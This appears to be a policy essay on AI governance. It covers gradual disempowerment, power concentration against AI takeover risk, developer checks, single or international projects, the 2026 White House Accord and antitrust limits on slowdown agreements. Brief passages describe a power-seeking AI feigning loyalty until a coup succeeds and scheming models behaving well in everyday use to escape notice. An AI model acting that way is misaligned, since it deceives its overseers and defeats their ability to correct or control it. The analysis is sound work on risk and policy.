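In his main story, companies buy AI software that manages their staff and recommends more profitable decisions. Those that automate less fall behind. The most automated firms begin trading materials, construction and manufacturing with one another, until together they can operate without outside help. Each firm's goal is roughly to produce as much as possible, though nobody fully understands the goals its software has learned.

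People are pleased at first, because goods are plentiful and cheap. Regulators can't follow the transactions, and those who enforce competition law look for harm to consumers and find none. In one version, countries with strict rules loosen them after losing business to more permissive ones. By the time people agree that the companies no longer serve them, they are too dependent to shut the companies down. The companies eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to survive.

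Critch tells the story several times with different details, such as software replacing engineers before managers or the banks automating instead of being bypassed, but it always ends the same way. The competitive pressure to produce continues whichever company takes each step, so making one company's AI safe doesn't remove it. He therefore wants to reduce that pressure as well as make individual systems safe. He thinks factories that build more factories might be more likely to appear with many competitors than with one, because competition favours whoever produces fastest.

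Suppose nine of ten equal companies keep people in charge of major decisions and grow by 10 per cent a year, while the tenth hands those decisions to AI and grows by 30 per cent. The tenth company's share of total output rises from 10 to 37 per cent after ten years and to 58 per cent after 15, even if the other nine never change their policy. A national law requiring human control at all ten would prevent this, but it would not bind companies in other countries.

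Critch also describes a much faster failure, in which two hostile countries each use AI to detect attacks and retaliate automatically. A malfunction in one country's system starts a war that kills everyone. Having people approve the retaliation doesn't help if they rely on the same faulty system for information. The war results partly from an accident and partly from the distrust that led the two countries to threaten each other with destruction.

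Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from the economy to governments and culture in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that all three serve people fairly well largely because they need people. Pay for labour makes up about 60 per cent of American GDP, and consumers, most of whom earn their money by working, account for about 70 per cent of spending. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, which limits how much it can harm them.

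If AI did most of the work, people would still have their votes and property, but institutions would have less reason to look after their interests. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that rely on oil revenue, where governments depend less on taxing citizens and so can ignore them more easily. A state funded by taxes on AI companies could behave similarly, and could also use AI to prevent protests.

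Using one institution to correct another may only move the problem. Suppose AI makes the economy ten times as large but eliminates wages, which used to make up 60 per cent of it. A 6 per cent tax on the new economy would replace all the lost wages, so nobody would have to be poor. But people would then rely for their income on a government that no longer needed their work or the taxes on it.

People may also get little warning. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise as AI spreads, then collapse before automation is complete. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

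### Whether everyone could lose power

Davidson disputes much of this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. If AI replaces workers, he argues, income will go to the owners of capital, who are people. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them heavily. People with money would also still decide which cultural products succeed. This reasoning leads to a small, rich elite rather than a world in which everybody has lost control.

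Davidson then asks how that elite could lose power. A few dozen people lead the main AI companies and the governments of the countries where they operate. If their AI systems were honest and did what they asked, the systems would warn them of the danger. Because the group is small and its members deal with one another repeatedly, they should be able to agree to avoid it. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

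A similar objection applies to Critch's story. A company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could be as automated and efficient as any other, and it is unclear why such a company would destroy the air its shareholders breathe.

Defenders of the gradual account reply that companies and states, not individuals, will decide what most AI systems aim for, and that these organisations may serve people badly once people are no longer needed. Proving that a system is trustworthy also takes time, so a company that skips the proof could win even if trustworthy AI is equally productive. Owning shares may not protect people for long, because new companies can replace the ones they invested in. Leaders also often ignore good advice, and even if a president follows an honest AI's advice to seek an agreement, a rival may not accept one.

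Davidson also expects a gradual process to give people time to understand the problem and respond, with help from AI. This seems right for losses that people can see and reverse, but less so for the wage example, where conditions improve until shortly before the collapse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises a related assumption in gradual scenarios, that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. A war, a financial crash or a political backlash could interrupt it.

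Some loss of direct control may even be desirable. Davidson argues that well-aligned AI could make many decisions better than people do, so refusing to hand them over could be a serious mistake. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably answer that people need some way to take back control of those decisions if the results disappoint them.

The number of developers affects how convincing these objections are. Davidson's best version of the gradual scenario has about 20 frontier companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of firms that adapt models for customers. In it, companies compete by selling AI that flatters its users and takes over more of their decisions, and people adopt beliefs that justify the arrangement. A few dozen leaders could hardly resolve this among themselves. Twenty companies form 190 pairs that have to trust each other, compared with three pairs among three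 companies. Having few developers therefore makes it easier to prevent a shared loss of control, but it also means fewer people need to cooperate to seize power.

### Which danger is greater

Who holds power over AI matters only if people keep control of it, so someone who expects advanced AI to seek power for itself will worry less about who gives it orders. On this view, limiting the number of developers could be worthwhile even if it concentrated power, because each additional developer could build a system nobody can control.

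A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how strong this objection is. Suppose a single project has a 90 per cent chance of keeping control of its AI and, if it does, a 30 per cent chance that its leaders seize power. The chance of avoiding both dangers is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 per cent. If having several developers reduced the chance of a seizure to 10 per cent, it would be the better choice as long as the chance of keeping control of AI stayed above 70 per cent, which is 20 percentage points lower than for the single project.

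If AI is so much harder to control that a single project has only a 40 per cent chance of managing it, the chance of avoiding both dangers is 28 per cent. Having several developers would then be safer only if it kept the chance of control above about 31 per cent, a reduction of no more than 9 points. The case for several developers therefore weakens as AI becomes harder to control, but it doesn't disappear.

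The risk of a human coup also overlaps with the risk of an AI takeover. People planning a coup would have to give AI control of weapons and communications while hiding the plan from most of the staff who could check the system. A power-seeking AI could exploit that secrecy, perhaps by pretending to be loyal until the coup succeeded. Preventing human coups could therefore prevent some AI takeovers.

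The comparison also depends on how fast a lead grows. While the leading companies are only weeks apart and progress at similar rates, each limits what the others can do, and a slow, shared loss of control deserves relatively more attention. If automated research lets the leader pull away, one developer could end up in charge even if there were five at the start. The limits the leader had already accepted would then matter more than the original number of competitors.

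Courts, legislatures and elections can counter either danger, but they need time to act and people to enforce their decisions. South Korea's parliament voted within hours, but it still relied on people to respect the vote. A court that takes months to rule cannot stop a sudden coup, though it can overturn the illegal steps of a leader who gathers power over several years.

A gradual loss of control gives institutions more time to respond than a coup does, but it weakens them as it proceeds, and there may be no single illegal act for a court to stop. Having more developers also helps less than it would in a coup, when a rival company could supply a legislature with the AI it needs to investigate and defend itself. If all companies are replacing human decisions with AI, they all have the same commercial reason to oppose limits on this.

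### Checks inside a developer

The number of developers doesn't show how many people inside each one would have to agree before it misused its AI. Five companies whose founders answer to nobody could be more dangerous than one project that divides authority among people who don't depend on one another.

A board is the usual check on a company's leader, but when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, it had to reinstate him because the staff threatened to leave. Anthropic gives a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to choose a majority of its directors. The trustees own no shares, so they don't profit from the company's growth, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement. If AI eventually does most of a developer's work, staff will have less power to rescue or restrain a chief executive. A board's decision will then take effect only if the AI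 systems and the people who run them obey the board.

Audits can reveal misuse that a board would miss. Outside experts could look for hidden loyalties in a model and its training data, and examine records of how the company's leaders use its AI. One per cent of the compute OpenAI used at the end of 2025 would be about 17,000 H100-equivalents, more than three times the number of chips in Britain's largest public AI supercomputer. A leader might be able to hide a private project of that size among ordinary experiments. The independent evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September 2026 could guard against this if they were allowed to check how leaders use AI as well as the models themselves.

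Dividing access prevents any one person from using the strongest systems alone. Suppose a sensitive request needs approval from three people, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of approving an illegal one. All three would approve it only 0.8 per cent of the time. If the chief executive appoints all three and can dismiss them, they may agree or refuse together, and the chance that all three approve could be close to 20 per cent. Davidson and colleagues recommend also sharing access outside the developer, so that other parts of government have capabilities to match those of the people they oversee.

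A single project could also train the models and let many companies adapt and sell them. Cotton-Barratt considers this a possible way to spread power, but the project would still be a single point of control. It could favour some companies or cut others off, so someone independent would have to supervise its decisions.

None of these checks deals with gradual disempowerment, since every developer could pass its audits while people lost influence over the economy as a whole. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring that loss directly, for example by tracking AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the amount of popular culture that people still create.

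Internal checks also last only as long as nobody can remove them. A separate company is harder to abolish than an internal check because its owners will defend it. Forethought's comparison lists this as an advantage of having several projects. If a government ran the only project, its auditors would have to be independent of the head of government, who might be the one planning to misuse the AI.

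## Single projects, joint projects and shared rules

A government that wants to change who builds advanced AI can merge the developers into one project, build AI jointly with other countries, or leave the companies separate and regulate them. These options differ in how hard developers within a country race each other, how hard countries race each other, how easy models are to steal, how few people control the AI, and how good the safety work is. They also differ in how feasible they are.

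### One Western project

In Forethought's note on a single Western AGI project, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson call development centralised if only one project trains new base models, the large general models that companies adapt into products. Development by several companies would not count as centralised, even under a strict licensing authority.

A merger would end the race between Western companies, but Hadshar and Davidson expect this to help less than it seems. Teams inside one project may still compete, and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition also encourages some safety work, because it gives companies reason to please customers, look for faults in rivals' systems and publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

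Pooling compute might lengthen the American lead over China. But China could respond by merging its own developers, perhaps more efficiently than the United States, or by trying to slow American progress, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Fewer projects might also produce fewer new ideas. Hadshar and Davidson therefore aren't certain that racing between the two countries would increase, but they think it probably would.

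The effect of centralisation on model theft is also uncertain. A single project would give attackers fewer security systems to break into, and it would have more money to spend on each and access to the government's best protection. It would also be a more valuable target, so serious attacks might begin earlier. If it grew much larger than the separate companies combined, it would have more staff and buildings to protect. Better security would stop most thieves, but China has more skill and money than most and would have a stronger motive than before. Centralisation might therefore do more to keep dangerous models from criminals than to protect the American lead.

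Hadshar and Davidson worry most that a single project would concentrate power. Without rivals, few people outside the project would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing, which would make an AI-enabled coup easier. The project would also have little reason to sell its best models widely and cheaply, so everyone else would have weaker tools. And it would work more closely with the government than several companies could, because it wouldn't have to share the president's attention.

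Their firmest conclusion is that nobody should be confident about whether centralisation would do more good or harm. Their best guess is that it would do more harm, because they have seen no design that would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own checks. They also expect the benefits to be small, since a government could regulate the race between companies at home and secure several of them instead of one.

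They list several ways this could be wrong. Adequate security might be affordable for only one project. Regulation of separate companies might fail, or China might lack the chips to respond. Someone might also design checks that last. Their conclusion also depends heavily on their estimate that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10 per cent, which is lower than many others in the field estimate. Someone who put it at 50 per cent would care more about ending the race and less about who won it.

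Critics of the note argue that one careless project can ruin the work of four careful ones. One of its authors replied that one careful project can also rescue the rest. If a company found a safe and commercially viable way to build AGI, its rivals would have no excuse for not copying it, and clear evidence that models scheme against their developers would alarm everyone. The critics doubt that the evidence will ever be clear. They think very few people could check a proof that a model was safe, and that a scheming model would behave well in everyday use, so customers would notice nothing wrong. Customers have also kept using capable models they knew sometimes lied. The author accepted this last point and became more worried about racing, but still thought two projects were probably better than one or six.

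Some people consider the question pointless because they expect development to centralise anyway. One reason is the rising cost of training, but Hadshar and Davidson reply that two projects can share the market and both survive if revenue is more than twice the cost. Another is that the leader may automate its research and move further ahead of everyone else. To prevent this, a government could make the leader sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute. Selling weights would also give thieves more places to steal them from. Heavy government involvement doesn't require a single project either, since governments already buy weapons from competing companies.

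### A national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the American government would take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. He thought no start-up could keep superintelligence safe from Chinese spies, and that such a powerful weapon needed a proper chain of command. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to race to AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. It also proposed long-term contracts for leading AI and cloud companies, so its plan might have left several developers in place.

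In 1942 the Manhattan Project had no existing atomic bomb industry to displace. It controlled the factories, the uranium and most of the relevant scientists, and its only customer was the military. AI companies already have customers around the world and investors who expect a return, so to create a single project, a government would have to buy them out, take them over or persuade them to merge.

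The project also failed to keep its bomb design secret. Spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, gave details to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949, four years after the first American test. Soviet scientists still had to build reactors and produce plutonium, whereas a thief who copies an AI model's weights gets a working product.

The Manhattan Project's history also supports Forethought's worry that a project set up to beat a rival is hard to stop. Many of its scientists joined because they feared a German bomb. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany would not build one, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left, but almost all his colleagues stayed.

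### An international project

Twelve European states founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. It runs accelerators that few of its members could afford alone, publishes its results and does no military work. It has no control over accelerators elsewhere, and the United States and Japan have built large ones of their own. A similar laboratory for AI would only add another developer unless governments also restricted the others.

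The comparison with CERN also fails because discovering a particle first brings prestige but little money or military power. An AI laboratory that published everything, as CERN does, would give its most dangerous methods to everyone. It would also cost far more than CERN, whose annual budget would pay for Anthropic's compute and infrastructure for roughly two weeks. CERN is therefore a better model for a shared safety laboratory, where publication is an advantage, than for the only developer of advanced AI.

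In 2023 Jason Hausenloy and colleagues proposed a stricter arrangement, the Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body allowed to build the most advanced AI. This would end the race if every important country joined and enforced the ban on other developers. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of dangerous nuclear work, but the Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the system was working. A country with the best AI would probably also want to keep it until it trusted the consortium, and its rivals would probably object for the same reason.

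Intelsat is a more commercial model. A group of mostly Western countries set it up in 1964 to run a global satellite network. Members' shares depended largely on how much they used the network, and the American company Comsat began with 61 per cent. Members who wanted to run separate international satellites had to consult Intelsat first, to avoid doing it serious economic harm. The United States had control at first, while its partners got a useful service and a share of the revenue. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

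Such terms could attract America's allies to an AI project, but China would be very unlikely to accept an American majority. The Soviet Union set up a rival satellite organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. That rivalry did little harm, but competing AI projects could race each other. AI models, unlike satellites, could also design their own successors, so a country with a majority in an AI project could use its models to gain an advantage so large that the other members' votes no longer mattered.

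### One trainer and many companies

A government could also divide the work instead of merging the companies. One body would train base models and test them for catastrophic risks, and several companies would adapt the models and sell products built on them. No company could gain by training the next base model first. Forethought suggests limiting the training body's rights to make money, lobby politicians, buy advertising or invest in the media, so that it would have fewer ways to turn its models into political power.

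It is hard to decide how to divide the work between the base model's trainer and the companies that build on it. Further training makes a base model much more capable, so companies could race at that stage instead. If the trainer also did the further training, it would have the strongest complete systems and leave little for the companies to do. Even if it left that training to the companies, it would need fairly complete systems to test for danger and to speed up its own research.

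Security would depend on where the weights were kept. If companies could adapt models only on the trainer's computers, thieves would have one main target, whereas giving copies of the weights to ten companies would add ten more.

### Helping a rival and building a public one

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project is safety-conscious, shares OpenAI's aims and is close to building AGI. The charter's example of a trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

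A promise like this could make a race safer by making defeat less bad for the loser. In the two-team example from *Racing to the precipice*, if a credible promise that the winner would share its success halved the enmity between the teams, the leader could raise its safety level from 0.4 to 0.8, and the chance of disaster would fall from 60 to 20 per cent.

OpenAI's promise is much weaker than that. OpenAI itself decides whether a rival is close enough and shares its aims, and nobody can make it keep its word. Because the lead changes so often, it would also be hard to agree on which company to assist. If the two companies did combine their work, the result would resemble a merger, with the same risk of concentrated power.

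A cautious public developer would not have to please investors. In 2025, Swiss public institutions released Apertus, an open model trained on a national supercomputer, though it was far behind the frontier. Through such a developer, the state gains staff who know how to train models, and public services gain an alternative to commercial products. Because its models are so far behind, it does not push the leading developers to move faster, but it also cannot study the newest dangers.

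Keeping up with the frontier would cost tens of billions of dollars a year, and a government that spent that much would probably expect to win. As in the race models, a newcomer close to the leader could then increase the danger even if it were careful.

### Sharing technology with a follower

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft paper, describes a bargain in which the leader in a technology race gives the follower some of its discoveries and the follower stops its own research. In the paper's model, two states can each pay to do research in every period. Research may produce a discovery, but it may also cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery could produce transformative AI, which ends the race, benefits the winner and harms the loser.

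Under the bargain, the leader gives the follower one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the follower starts researching, the race resumes permanently.

In one of their examples, each state doing research has a 40 per cent chance of making a discovery in each period, and each discovery has a 10 per cent chance of producing transformative AI. A discovery is worth 0.9 per period to a state that holds it alone, or 0.45 to each state if both have it. The leader therefore gains 0.9 per period from a new discovery and loses 0.45 per period by giving away an old one. The bargain also cuts each state's expected losses from accidents from 0.5 to 0.25 per period, because only one of them is doing research.

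Whether the bargain lasts depends on how many discoveries apart they are:

- If the gap is one discovery, the follower has a good chance of overtaking and prefers to race.
- If the gap is two, both keep the bargain.
- If the gap is three or more, the follower is so unlikely to catch up that the leader stops sharing.

A large gap doesn't end the race in this example, because ordinary discoveries are valuable enough for the follower to continue research even with almost no hope of winning. A distant follower would give up on its own if these discoveries were worth less, but if they were worth too much, no gap would make the bargain work. When accidents are very harmful, a leader may keep sharing however far ahead it is, just to stop the follower's research. Stafford and Trager also find that higher stakes can help, since a leader with more to lose from being overtaken will keep sharing until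 the gap is larger.

Money can't replace technology in this bargain. A follower could spend a single large payment on the race. Regular payments would end once the follower had fallen too far behind to be a threat, and the follower would foresee this and refuse the deal. Shared discoveries keep the follower close enough to credibly threaten to resume racing.

The historical precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states give up nuclear weapons and receive help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so, though alliances with nuclear powers also partly explain this. Civilian and military nuclear work overlap, and inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium. But the same general AI model can help to design medicines, weapons and better AI, so a leader that shared an older model could be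 helping the follower do the research that the follower had promised to stop.

The United States also has less to offer China than the model assumes. Chinese developers are only months behind, and open-weight models and distillation already help them catch up. Stafford and Trager leave open how to measure a discovery in practice, though they suggest the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date.

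### Keeping several companies

The table compares these arrangements with leaving the companies separate, either under voluntary commitments, as in late 2026, or under a binding limit on speed. The entries are judgements based on the arguments above and on the models of racing.

| Arrangement | Racing at home | Racing abroad | Protection against theft | Control by a few | Safety work | Feasibility |
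|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One national project | Mostly ends | Probably increases | Better, but a bigger target | Highest risk | More time, fewer outside checks | Hard without a crisis |
| One international project | Ends among members | Ends only if rivals join | More countries with access | Depends on voting rules | Pools experts | Very hard |
| One trainer, many companies | Moves to later training | Probably increases | Good if weights stay in one place | High unless limits on the trainer last | Depends heavily on the trainer | Hard |
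| Technology-sharing bargain | Little change | Falls if the gap is right | Leader gives some technology away | Leader's position becomes safer | Fewer accidents | Needs trust and monitoring |
| Separate companies, voluntary commitments | Continues | Little change | Varies by company | Lower while they stay close | Several approaches, little time | Already exists |
| Separate companies, binding speed limit | Falls sharply | Rivals may catch up | Varies by company | Lower, but regulator gains power | Several approaches, more time | Needs a new law |

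OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its members share information about weaknesses in their models and about attempts to misuse them, but the forum can't make a member delay a release. Cooperation between its members can also serve their commercial interests. According to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were reported in April 2026 to be working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models.

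Outside audits give more protection if the auditor can report bad news. Under most voluntary schemes the company chooses and pays its auditor. Suppose a system has a serious flaw, and each of four auditors has an independent 10 per cent chance of missing it. A company that hired all four and published only the most favourable report would have a 34 per cent chance of getting a clean report. A public body could prevent this by assigning the auditor, or by requiring companies to disclose every audit they start.

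Some laws already bind every large developer that sells in a given jurisdiction. California's frontier AI law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that Illinois requires safety audits and that California has created a process for validating AI auditors. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and lets the European Commission fine them or have a model withdrawn from the EU market. None of these laws limits how fast a company may develop its next model.

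### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to four layers of oversight:

- controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and problems get fixed
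- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives their reports

The accord is voluntary and contains no penalties. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify one method of testing, so a good result at one company may mean less than the same result at another. It also doesn't require companies to publish their auditors' findings. The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law.

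CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies met administration officials on 3 December and set some deadlines. By the end of 2026 each company was to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls were to follow by 31 January 2027. The companies said only that they would "aim" for their board committees to meet by the same date. These deadlines can be used to check whether a company has set up its oversight, but not whether that oversight works.

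Gan uses his model of racing developers to estimate the most such an accord could do. If audits led every developer to raise the share of compute it devotes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, each would also race harder, raising the share devoted to capability research from 50 to 75 per cent. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. If developers also followed a common rule on research, the chance would fall to 4 per cent. These figures are illustrative, but the accord would not remove the advantage of arriving first.

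Voluntary commitments can also weaken when governments change. The Biden administration obtained safety promises from leading AI companies in 2023. After Trump won the 2024 election, a reporter asked 16 of the companies whether they would keep their promises, and only some explicitly said yes, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* (2024). Trump's accord covers some of the same topics, including outside testing. Companies may have continued the work in the meantime, but the public had no firm promise that they would.

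### What competition law allows

American competition law treats an agreement between rivals to produce less as one of the worst offences. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that courts use two main approaches under the Sherman Act of 1890. They condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, without examining their effects. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

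An agreement to slow AI development could fall into the first group. If it did, courts would probably not accept its safety benefits as a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an argument by American engineers that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings. An agreement to fund safety research together, with each company still setting its own pace of development, would have a much better chance of being found legal. An American law on cooperative research also offers partial protection by requiring courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research and standard-setting.

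Subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, six days after Amodei called for a slower pace and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed. The subscribers say the companies made an illegal agreement that makes the subscriptions less valuable. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports their argument that the law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". But they don't object to a company slowing down on its own (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026) or to companies asking the government for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Public statements of support are weaker evidence of an agreement than a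 plan with limits and deadlines would be.

Antitrust officials seem to accept much cooperation on safety. A 2014 statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said companies could usually share technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* treats this as a template for sharing incident reports, methods of defence and information about weaknesses in AI models. The legal risk rises when rivals discuss release dates, spending on training or limits on what models can do. Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance, but its approval wouldn't prevent private lawsuits.

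The accord's signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and Crowell & Moring warns that this could raise competition concerns. A standard for reporting accidents should raise few such concerns, but one barring any company from training a more capable model until all have passed a test would be much closer to an agreement to slow down. The coordinated pauses that Alaga and Schuett proposed would face the same difficulty unless the government required them.

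Competition law therefore mainly obstructs private agreements on speed. Companies would also struggle to enforce such an agreement, because courts don't enforce illegal contracts. A law that limited every developer's speed would avoid both problems.

Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety discussions. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. In September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, had said that his company needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. The same article describes a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would let companies share information about loss of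 control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal from them. The bill covers only information sharing, so it would not legalise an agreement to slow development.

### Whether safety rules protect established companies

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, suspects that large AI companies want regulation and an exemption to keep out challengers, which he called "moat-digging". Safety rules can have this effect even if nobody intends it, because much of the cost of compliance is the same for large and small companies. If testing and audits cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.04 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at its May 2026 rate, but 20 per cent of the revenue of a company earning $100 million.

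Established companies may also influence the tests. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, a critical commentary, points out that a developer that helps set a safety threshold can affect when a rival's model is allowed onto the market. A company could in good faith favour the tests it already knows how to pass. It might, for example, support a rule requiring every model to run on its developer's servers, which would prevent some misuse but also ban open-weight competitors.

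The objection is weaker against rules that apply only to the largest developers, such as much of California's law. But exempting small companies is risky, because one may eventually build something as dangerous as today's frontier models. A rule based on what a model can do would cover that developer, and the government could pay for its tests so that the cost didn't keep it out of the market. A public body would then have to write the tests and update them every few months.
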